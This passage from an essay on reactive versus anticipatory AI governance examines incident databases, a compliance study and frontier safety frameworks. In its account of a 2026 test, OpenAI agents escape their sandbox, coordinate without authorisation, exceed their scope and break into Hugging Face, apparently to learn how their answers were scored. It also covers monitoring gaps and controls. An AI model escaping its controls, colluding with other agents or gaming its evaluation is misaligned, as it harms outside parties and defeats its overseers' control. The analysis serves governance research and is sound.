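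Even the basic gain depends on employers behaving as they did under the old rule. If they learn that four years of high injury counts will lead to an inspection, some may make their workplaces safer in advance, while others may stop recording injuries.

OSHA has since changed its rule. According to Claims Journal, the current programme selects workplaces with high injury rates in 2023, and those whose rates rose between 2021 and 2023 to at least twice the private-sector average. It uses several years of data to look for a rising trend instead of a high average. That may catch a workplace that is becoming more dangerous, but a rate that goes from 4 to 5 to 6 can also be due to chance, and the trend criterion would miss a workplace that stays at 5 every year.

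The larger gap in the evidence is that the targeting study covered only workplaces already on OSHA's lists for their high injury rates. Nobody tested whether software could find dangerous workplaces with clean records, a warning that reactive governance can't provide. OSHA could test this fairly cheaply. Its programme already includes some workplaces that report unusually few injuries, originally to check whether they were reporting honestly. The agency could use software to predict which of these are likely to have serious injuries soon, inspect a random half of the workplaces it flags, and follow both halves for five years.

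## AI incident records and the claim for proactive governance

Researchers could evaluate OSHA's inspections because the agency had a list of workplaces and a count of injuries at each, including workplaces with no injuries. There is no such list for AI systems. Often only the companies that build or use a system know where it is running, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of what 36 experts discussed in London in December 2025. Public knowledge of AI incidents comes mainly from two collections of press reports. One group of researchers has used the older collection to argue for proactive governance, and the strength of their argument depends on how the collection's editors gathered the cases.

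### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database's editors record any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so it includes near misses and unproven allegations. Anyone can submit a report. To build the initial collection, a research assistant took search terms from links that two researchers had assembled, then read the relevant results on the first three pages of Google. According to the database, its records should therefore be treated as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong in the industry.

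The editors' interests affect how many incidents the database records. They added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), compared with 108 in the three months covered by Atherton's February 2026 roundup. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake videos around the country's election and searched back through local news, which accounts for more than a third of the increase. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The new entries also include events from as early as 2020, so the totals for past years keep changing.

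Entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The editors recorded one incident when Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two incidents when two delivery robots crashed into bus shelters in Chicago.

The other collection belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and is compiled largely by software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that relate to AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way,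 and the OECD gives the event the most common label. Another model merges duplicates.

This is an efficient way to follow the news, but some of the results are odd. The hazards listed for 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, include a warning about a future collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. One incident combines an attack on Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and the Canadian attack also seems to have its own entry. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to record an article published more than four days after an event as a separate event.

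### Why the rising count says little

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 over the preceding months.

The OECD's running total of incidents and hazards has since grown faster. It rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026, on an earlier copy of the OECD page, to about 19,533 at the start of December. That is roughly 33 a day, compared with about ten a day implied by a monthly average of 300. The two figures may not cover the same categories, and the OECD has been re-sorting its older cases since it changed its method in November 2024, so the difference doesn't show that AI became three times as harmful within a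 year. The OECD's description of its method gives the daily number as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

Even a perfectly consistent count would not show whether AI was becoming safer, because nobody knows how much people used it or what share of incidents reached the press. Suppose that in one year companies run a million AI systems, and journalists report 200 incidents, which is a tenth of the true number. There were really 2,000 incidents, or 2 per 1,000 systems. The next year journalists report 300. The invented figures below show three ways that could happen:

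| Systems in use in the second year | Share of incidents reported | True number of incidents | Incidents per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 3,000 | 3 (up by half) |
| 3 million | 10% | 3,000 | 1 (down by half) |
| 3 million | 5% | 6,000 | 2 (unchanged) |

All three produce the same headline about a 50% rise.

The OECD offers a partial remedy by comparing incidents with other AI news, and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the share would also fall if newspapers published more about AI companies' finances. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* appropriately describes its trends as patterns in media coverage.

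Aviation has better incident records than AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. An analyst can combine that figure with the number of reported collisions and the number of flights to estimate a collision rate. The OECD can say only that its AI records probably cover a subset of the incidents that occur.

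### The study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to check whether companies did what regulators expect when their systems failed. They started with 1,365 records and kept those from 2020 onwards that concerned the governance of systems in use. They removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

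Their software then searched the press reports and the database's fields for signs that the company had met nine provisions. These came from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In 77.1% of incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes into use. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually only after it had done harm.

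Internal monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, and Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of these as compliant or partially compliant with Article 72. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders brought the remaining 456 to light, and only 5.3% of those got the same rating. The researchers conclude that shifting from reactive to proactive governance is "potentially the highest-leverage intervention available" for reducing AI harms.

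The comparison can't support that conclusion, even if every number is right, because it measures compliance rather than harm. All 21 compliant cases in the internally detected group were still incidents.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly circular. To decide whether a company had complied with Article 72, the researchers looked for words about monitoring and at how the incident was detected, so a company that detected a problem through its own monitoring got credit for monitoring. A fire service would make a similar mistake if it recorded a house as having a smoke alarm whenever an alarm alerted the family to a fire. It would find that nearly all the fires detected by alarms were in houses with alarms, but it would not learn whether alarms save lives. Mumtaz and colleagues report that chance would produce a gap as large as theirs less than once in 1,000 times, but this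 doesn't resolve the problem, because their definition of compliance partly created the gap.

They find further support in the NIST framework, under which 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. They describe the two frameworks as independent, but they looked for monitoring under both and used the same press reports. The gap is much smaller under NIST than under the other framework, as one would expect if monitoring counted for only part of the NIST score.

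### Only failures, and only what journalists wrote

The sample also contains no systems that worked. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 24 incidents came from companies with good monitoring and the 456 from companies without it. If each group ran 10,000 systems, the unmonitored ones failed 19 times as often. But if the monitored group had 500 systems and the unmonitored group had 50,000, the monitored ones failed about five times as often (4.8% against 0.9%). The study's data fit both scenarios. A database of failures also leaves out the best results of monitoring, the faults that engineers fix before anyone outside the company hears about them.

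Mumtaz and colleagues also treat safeguards as missing when news reports don't mention them. They found no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, a document that EU law requires before certain risky uses of personal data, in 99.6% of incidents. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention such a document, and companies seldom publish them. The researchers say in their methods that missing evidence is different from non-compliance, but in a later table they list these assessments as "99.6% absent". The same table lists incident response plans as missing in 92.7% of cases, although companies withdrew or suspended their systems in more than half. Some of these companies presumably improvised, but others may have followed a plan that news reports didn't mention.

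Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of companies' own records of faults in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Many of those faults were probably outages and other technical problems that would never make the news, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from a press archive. Still, companies appear to detect 5% of incidents themselves in the press archive and about 60% in an engineering log, so the choice of source can affect the measured share far more than anything the companies do.

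Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They say that 24 cases is a small group, that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably leaves out incidents that companies resolved privately. They warn against reading the comparison as a causal effect, and they want experts to check the automated coding. Yet they use the 24 cases as a "natural proxy" for proactive governance and project that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%. The caveats are right and leave no basis for the projection. The records support only a narrower finding, that when the public learns about a failing AI system, it's rarely because the company's own monitoring caught the problem.

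### Duties that had not yet begun

There is also a legal problem with calling these companies non-compliant, because none of them had a duty under Article 72 or 73 of the AI Act when its system failed. Those articles, on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The researchers probably downloaded the database in about February 2026, since their copy had 1,365 records and Atherton's numbering had reached 1,361 by the end of January.

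The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Since Articles 72 and 73 of the Act concern high-risk systems, they should have little practical effect before those dates. The main comparison also covers all 480 incidents, including any that involved systems outside the high-risk category or the European market.

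The EU's data protection law did apply throughout the period, and the researchers judged it relevant to 219 incidents. For 92.2% of these, they had too little evidence to say whether the company had complied.

The 77.1% figure could still be useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the exercise in 2029 to see whether signs of monitoring have become more common in press reports. They would have to leave the method of detection out of the definition, and they still wouldn't know whether there were fewer incidents.

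### What the laws require before and after harm

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States combine anticipatory and reactive duties:

| Law | Before harm | After an incident | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Manage risks, assess conformity before sale, monitor in use | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Publish a safety framework | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
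| New York's RAISE Act (frontier models) | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents, using California's definition | January 2027 |

The EU also has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These rules began to apply in August 2025 and include a duty to report serious incidents. According to Wei and Heim (2026), China and South Korea had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by November 2025, although China's mandate concerns illegal content.

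Because each law imposes both kinds of duty on the same companies, a later fall in incidents won't show which kind worked. The laws also differ in what counts as an incident. Article 73 requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. California mostly requires harm too, but it makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An escape that injures nobody, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, would apparently have to be reported only if it fit that exception.

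An earlier version of New York's law had a much higher threshold, which tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Regulators would have received very few reports under that definition, and evaluators would have had the same shortage of data they face with oil platforms.

### Near misses and the dispute over precaution

Sidhu and colleagues point out that high-risk industries routinely record near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also describe a disagreement about which reports should be compulsory. Some researchers want to require companies to report every incident and near miss, while The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

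The voluntary option has better support from other industries. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American sectors and found few systems that pursued both learning and punishment, because the two goals require opposite designs. In aviation, the FAA eased reporters' fear of punishment by having NASA run one of its main voluntary systems. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee reporters' anonymity. An AI equivalent would need a similar host. Government institutes that test AI models might be candidates, since they generally have no enforcement powers.

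Wei and Heim also argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people. After a pesticide poisoning, for instance, a farm worker, a doctor and a poison control centre may each know something different. With AI, the developer may know how the model behaves, while only a hospital or bank can see what happened to the patient or customer.

Any successful reporting system would make AI look more dangerous at first, as in the example of the railway that stopped punishing staff. Governments that want to use the figures for evaluation would need to decide, before the system starts, what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 10,000 people, the total could be one or 10,000.

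The experts in London also disagreed about whether to act before incidents occur. Supporters of precaution argued that AI could cause rapid, irreversible, large-scale harm, so companies should identify plausible incidents and plan for them before release. Supporters of a reactive approach replied that such requirements can be burdensome and speculative, and that governments will struggle to maintain political support for them once opponents call them overreach. They preferred to build the capacity to respond as evidence of real incidents accumulated.

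The Future Society mainly favours precaution, although it says its recommendations don't represent a consensus. It wants frontier AI companies to adopt major accident prevention policies modelled on those of high-hazard industries, with safety management systems and independent checks before release, an approach it calls "anticipatory governance". It cites those industries' decades of experience, but the measured effects of safety cases and process-safety rules on major accidents are much less certain than the recommendation implies.

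The dispute between reactive and proactive governance is partly about which harms each side has in mind. The reactive side has a reasonable case when harms are small, visible and easy to correct. Atherton's latest roundup groups 19 failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records, many of them invented citations in court filings. A judge can sanction the lawyer, and other lawyers learn to check their citations. Waiting for an incident to learn from is unacceptable if the first one could kill thousands of people, and it works poorly if the harm is hard to trace to an AI system.

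A middle approach is to match past incidents to the ways an organisation plans to use AI, so that it can prevent a repeat. Staff at the AI Incident Database described doing this in August 2026, and the warehouse company did it when it ordered speed limiters for its second building. This approach needs no speculation, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

### A study that could test the claim

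Mumtaz and colleagues have only a database of past incidents, so they are right that they "cannot run a controlled experiment". But a hospital network, a large employer or a regulator could run one.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI tool to draft medication lists for patients going home, and all of them already investigate errors that harm patients. Researchers want to know whether it helps to add anticipatory measures, namely a hazard analysis, continuous monitoring of the tool's output, and a named person with the authority to switch it off. They randomly divide the hospitals into four groups of 50, and a new group introduces the measures every six months. Every hospital eventually gets the measures, which should make recruitment easier than in a trial that leaves half of them out.

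In each six-month period, the researchers compare hospitals that have started the hazard analysis with those still waiting. A simple before-and-after comparison would be especially unreliable in AI, where the developer may replace the underlying model several times during a study. If a better model reduced errors everywhere, the improvement would look like an effect of the hazard analysis. Comparing hospitals within the same period avoids this problem because both groups get the new model at the same time.

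The tool logs every list it drafts, so the exposure is known. Errors are harder to measure, because hospitals with better monitoring will discover more of their own and could appear less safe. The researchers should therefore ignore the hospitals' reports and have pharmacists check a random sample of lists without knowing which group each list came from. They should also publish their definition of a serious error and their statistical method before they see any results, because OSHA's lottery has produced two different estimates.

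If 2% of the lists contain a serious error, the pharmacists would have to check about 17,000 lists from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%. The real number would be higher, because errors tend to cluster in particular hospitals. That is a lot of work, but a national health service could do it.

The researchers could also find out where the measures failed by checking, for each serious error, whether the hospital's hazard analysis had listed that kind of error and whether anyone had acted on it. If the analysis had listed most of the errors but nobody had acted on them, listing more hazards wouldn't help.

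If a hospital in the first group discovers a fault and the developer corrects it for every customer, patients at the waiting hospitals also benefit, so the comparison would understate the effect of monitoring. Studies of factories have no close parallel to this problem. The researchers could record such corrections and estimate their effect separately. Alternatively, they could assign whole products to the groups instead of hospitals, but they would need many more products than most markets have.

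New laws are unlikely to create an equally good test by accident. The EU's two deadlines are eight months apart, but they apply to different kinds of system, such as hiring tools and lifts, which are hard to compare. California's law took effect a year before New York's, but the same few developers sell the same models in both states. Self-driving cars are more promising because American companies already have to report crashes, and miles driven measure exposure. However, only a handful of companies run large fleets.

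Even the hospital trial would provide evidence only about common errors. If the tool had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster at each hospital, the 200 hospitals together would have one about every 50 years.

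## Frontier AI developers: risk frameworks and the incidents of 2026

The hospital trial would provide little evidence about disasters, which the developers of the most capable AI models say they most want to prevent. Their main tool is the frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. This is a fairly pure form of anticipatory governance, because the harms haven't happened yet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that developers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested part of this policy.

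### From capability tests to safeguards

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties. The framework deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It adds a capability to this list only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure how close a model is to it. The harm must also be newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

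Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have safeguards while it develops a Critical model, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

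To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They decide in advance which score would suggest that it has. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests by experts, and judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

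Other developers have policies like this. OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards are similar to those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its own protection stronger than the competitor's. A British offshore operator, by contrast, can't justify leaving out a fire wall by pointing to a neighbouring platform that doesn't have one.

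Another weakness is that developers learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, so the model may first do something dangerous during a test. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. The company starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it can apply the framework during development if its forecasts justify that.

### What a safety case for an AI system would argue

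OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support a safety case for an AI model when the danger comes from the model itself, rather than from a malicious user. A sceptical reviewer might ask for evidence along these lines:

| Claim about the model | Evidence a reviewer might want |
|---|---|
| It can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of its capabilities |
| Its values keep it from causing harm, even in new situations | Tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour |
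| It follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm | Tests with vague or conflicting instructions |
| People and other AI systems would detect and stop the harm | Trials of the monitoring, including how fast staff respond |
| It has no access to the means of causing harm | Attempts by specialists to get out of its environment |

If a test is meant to find out whether a model can hack into computers, the developer can't rely on the first claim and has to support some of the others.

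Suppose a developer runs 20,000 copies of a model in such a test, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, the isolated computer environment where it works. The developer should expect two escapes on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. If monitoring stops nine in ten escapes before they do harm, the chance of a harmful one falls to 18%. If training and instructions also make the copies a hundred times less likely to try to escape, that chance falls to 0.2%. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently and one copy's escape doesn't help the others.

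### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. Agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

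METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The damage was therefore far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The break-in was an incident because OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it was more like a precursor to the disasters the framework is meant to prevent, as a gas leak can be to an explosion.

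### What the policy had foreseen

OpenAI had described the general hazard 15 months earlier in the cybersecurity section of its framework. It warned that a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal use of models with High capability in cybersecurity.

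*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by outside researchers (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), argued in January that auditors should examine how companies use models internally, because harm can occur even if the public never gets access to a model.

The form of the incident was harder to foresee. OpenAI's risk tables include a model colluding with the models that oversee it, but not hundreds of test agents pooling their work. One of the outside investigators used part of a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence to describe what had surprised her.

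The failure was mainly in the precautions. OpenAI had deliberately left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated this monitoring on its main training runs and on internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest activities. The main protection left was the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested. This situation matches that of the developer in the invented example that had an 86% chance of an escape.

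After the break-in, OpenAI reran the test to measure how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is unusually direct evidence that a precaution reduces a precursor to incidents, since researchers can change the safeguards and keep the tasks the same. But the evidence comes from the company itself, and "can" may mean the best result of several. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough, because it would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July the agents learned from one another.

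A hazard analysis could also have covered what an agent does when its task can't be done. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now tries to train its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen trouble well before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The sequence below comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

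| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get internet access without permission | Around this time, an internal team notices such access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service | The security team repairs the service, and tests resume on 7 July |
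| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | OpenAI asks the next day whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Outside investigators begin work later in July |
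| 5 August | OpenAI gives a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference | The public learns about the earlier incidents in training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public learns that OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this activity in May |

The first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI's response in early July resembles MMA's response to Transport Canada's inspectors. In both cases, staff corrected the particular fault and then resumed the operation. The managers who handled the outage didn't know how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had noticed such messages in May.

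Hindsight makes the early signs look clearer than they were. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped a test for every odd event might never finish one. But by 5 July, staff knew that agents under test had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. Keeping the tests on hold while someone worked out why would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

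Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves. A hazard analysis should look for this kind of side effect, in which a safeguard against misuse hinders the emergency response.

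### Who investigated

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand transcripts and produced a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to learn how it is scored.

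But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It excluded the May warnings, its own investigation and its planned corrections, so the only public account of why nobody acted earlier is OpenAI's. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that, while editing, it was aware that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience was too unpleasant. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure because it doesn't depend on airlines to invite it.

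METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with enough access to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would go further by examining a company's safety decisions before anything went wrong, but they judge the two most demanding of their four audit levels infeasible for now.

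### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that a single failure shouldn't give an agent internet access. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The company pays this whether or not the monitoring prevents an incident, as a chemical plant does when it installs a larger relief valve.

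The change in the burden of proof may matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if they had rated that alert as one of the most severe, they would have needed to show that it was false to let the run continue.

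OpenAI added a system called Control Room on 9 November, according to its *Safety* page. The system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring, which would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the July incident in mind. The alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

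A second incident provided a better test. Isolation failed again on 20 September, two months after the break-in, when a model in training got limited internet access despite the stricter controls. This time, monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In response, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. One case isn't enough to judge how reliable the new system is, but it is some evidence that OpenAI had become better at acting on warnings.

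### Could the warnings have helped other companies?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to incidents in which models from OpenAI and other leading developers escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing. An early warning from any of these developers might therefore have helped the others.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement within a day or so of identifying them, but it took much longer to disclose the precursors, which occurred in May. Another developer could learn on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked a company, and on 21 July that the agents had come from a test much like its own. OpenAI didn't describe the May incidents until Black Hat, in a presentation that Fortune dates to 5 August, and didn't reveal until 26 August that its staff had first noticed them about ten weeks before that presentation. If OpenAI had shared them in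 early June, other developers would have had about five weeks to check their tests before the break-in.

Hugging Face might have benefited most from a warning. In May, agents in training used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The agents in the July attack also used exposed credentials, although OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the attack. A warning could have prompted Hugging Face to search for exposed credentials and cancel them.

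OpenAI did quickly report the flaw that the agents had exploited, telling the software's maker on 6 July, a day after finding that they had taken over the internal service. Security researchers have long had a routine for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it, but AI developers had no comparable routine for reporting that agents under test were messaging one another and trying to reach the internet.

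Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a developer can't count on such a generous response. An anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation would reduce the fear of reporting, but there are so few leading developers that a detailed report would probably be easy to trace.

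### Training pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI also delayed or restricted valuable work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence that its framework and its new controls have some force:

| Decision | Reason | Forecast or recorded event? |
|---|---|---|
| July: stop all training and use of the research model behind the attack | The break-in | Recorded harm |
| August: pause reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks, and keep the largest planned run on hold | The break-in, and early evidence about a new model called Astra | Both |
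| August: apply the strictest security controls to Astra | Evidence that it might have Critical hacking ability | Forecast |
| September: stop training and testing the most capable models for 11 days | A model's limited internet access | Recorded loss of control |
| Autumn: hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its behaviour in internal tests | Forecast |

Supporters of anticipatory governance can reasonably cite GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the decision. The company gave up revenue in response to a test result, before the model had harmed any customers. But it did so after a summer in which it had seen what agents could do outside their authorised scope, and nobody can say whether it would have been as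 cautious in June.

The treatment of the original Astra model is a more mixed example. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might have Critical cybersecurity capability, tightened its controls, and made the designation official on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. This is roughly how a threshold is supposed to work. But in 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, and the update was still unfinished on 18 August. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Many of Astra's workloads stopped, but others continued under the new controls. This complied with the rule only if those controls met the Critical standard, which OpenAI's published framework hadn't yet defined.

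### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases for its training runs. IT之家 reports that they require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and that OpenAI accepts that they will slow its releases. Such a safety case would have addressed the gap in July, because someone would have had to either explain why the sandbox alone was enough or switch on the monitoring.

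A safety case would be less useful if the people who write it also want the run to continue, since they would be prone to the confirmation bias that critics of safety cases describe. OpenAI doesn't need a regulator's acceptance before it proceeds, so much depends on how willing its own reviewers are to say no.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough (РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026)). The common rule, still only a proposal, is meant partly to keep cautious companies from losing business to careless ones. It would also make it harder for a company to cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its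 own.

### Why nobody can count the harm prevented

Withheld releases can't simply be counted as prevented incidents, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the models had been released. Suppose developers hold back ten models, each of which would have had a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. On average, this would prevent half an incident, but there is a 60% chance that none of the ten would have caused one, and the record would look the same either way. Holding a model back may also only delay some of the harm, if the company later releases it with the same fault or a competitor releases a similar model.

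The break-in doesn't prove that frameworks fail, either. It is one event, from tests run without most of OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the number of similar tests that ended safely isn't public.

Precursors are easier to count, and AI developers have an advantage over railways and oil companies in counting them. If a railway worker doesn't report a near miss, there is usually no record of it. An AI developer can keep the transcript of every test and search it again years later. After the break-in, OpenAI applied its latest monitoring methods to millions of earlier records and found that attempts to probe the computer environment had become more common during one training run.

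Developers could use the same method to publish the number of attempted escapes per 1,000 test runs, applying one version of the monitoring software to old and new transcripts. A fall in this rate would then reflect more than a change in reporting, provided that models hadn't learned to hide their intentions from the monitor.

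## When anticipation works, and which conditions AI meets

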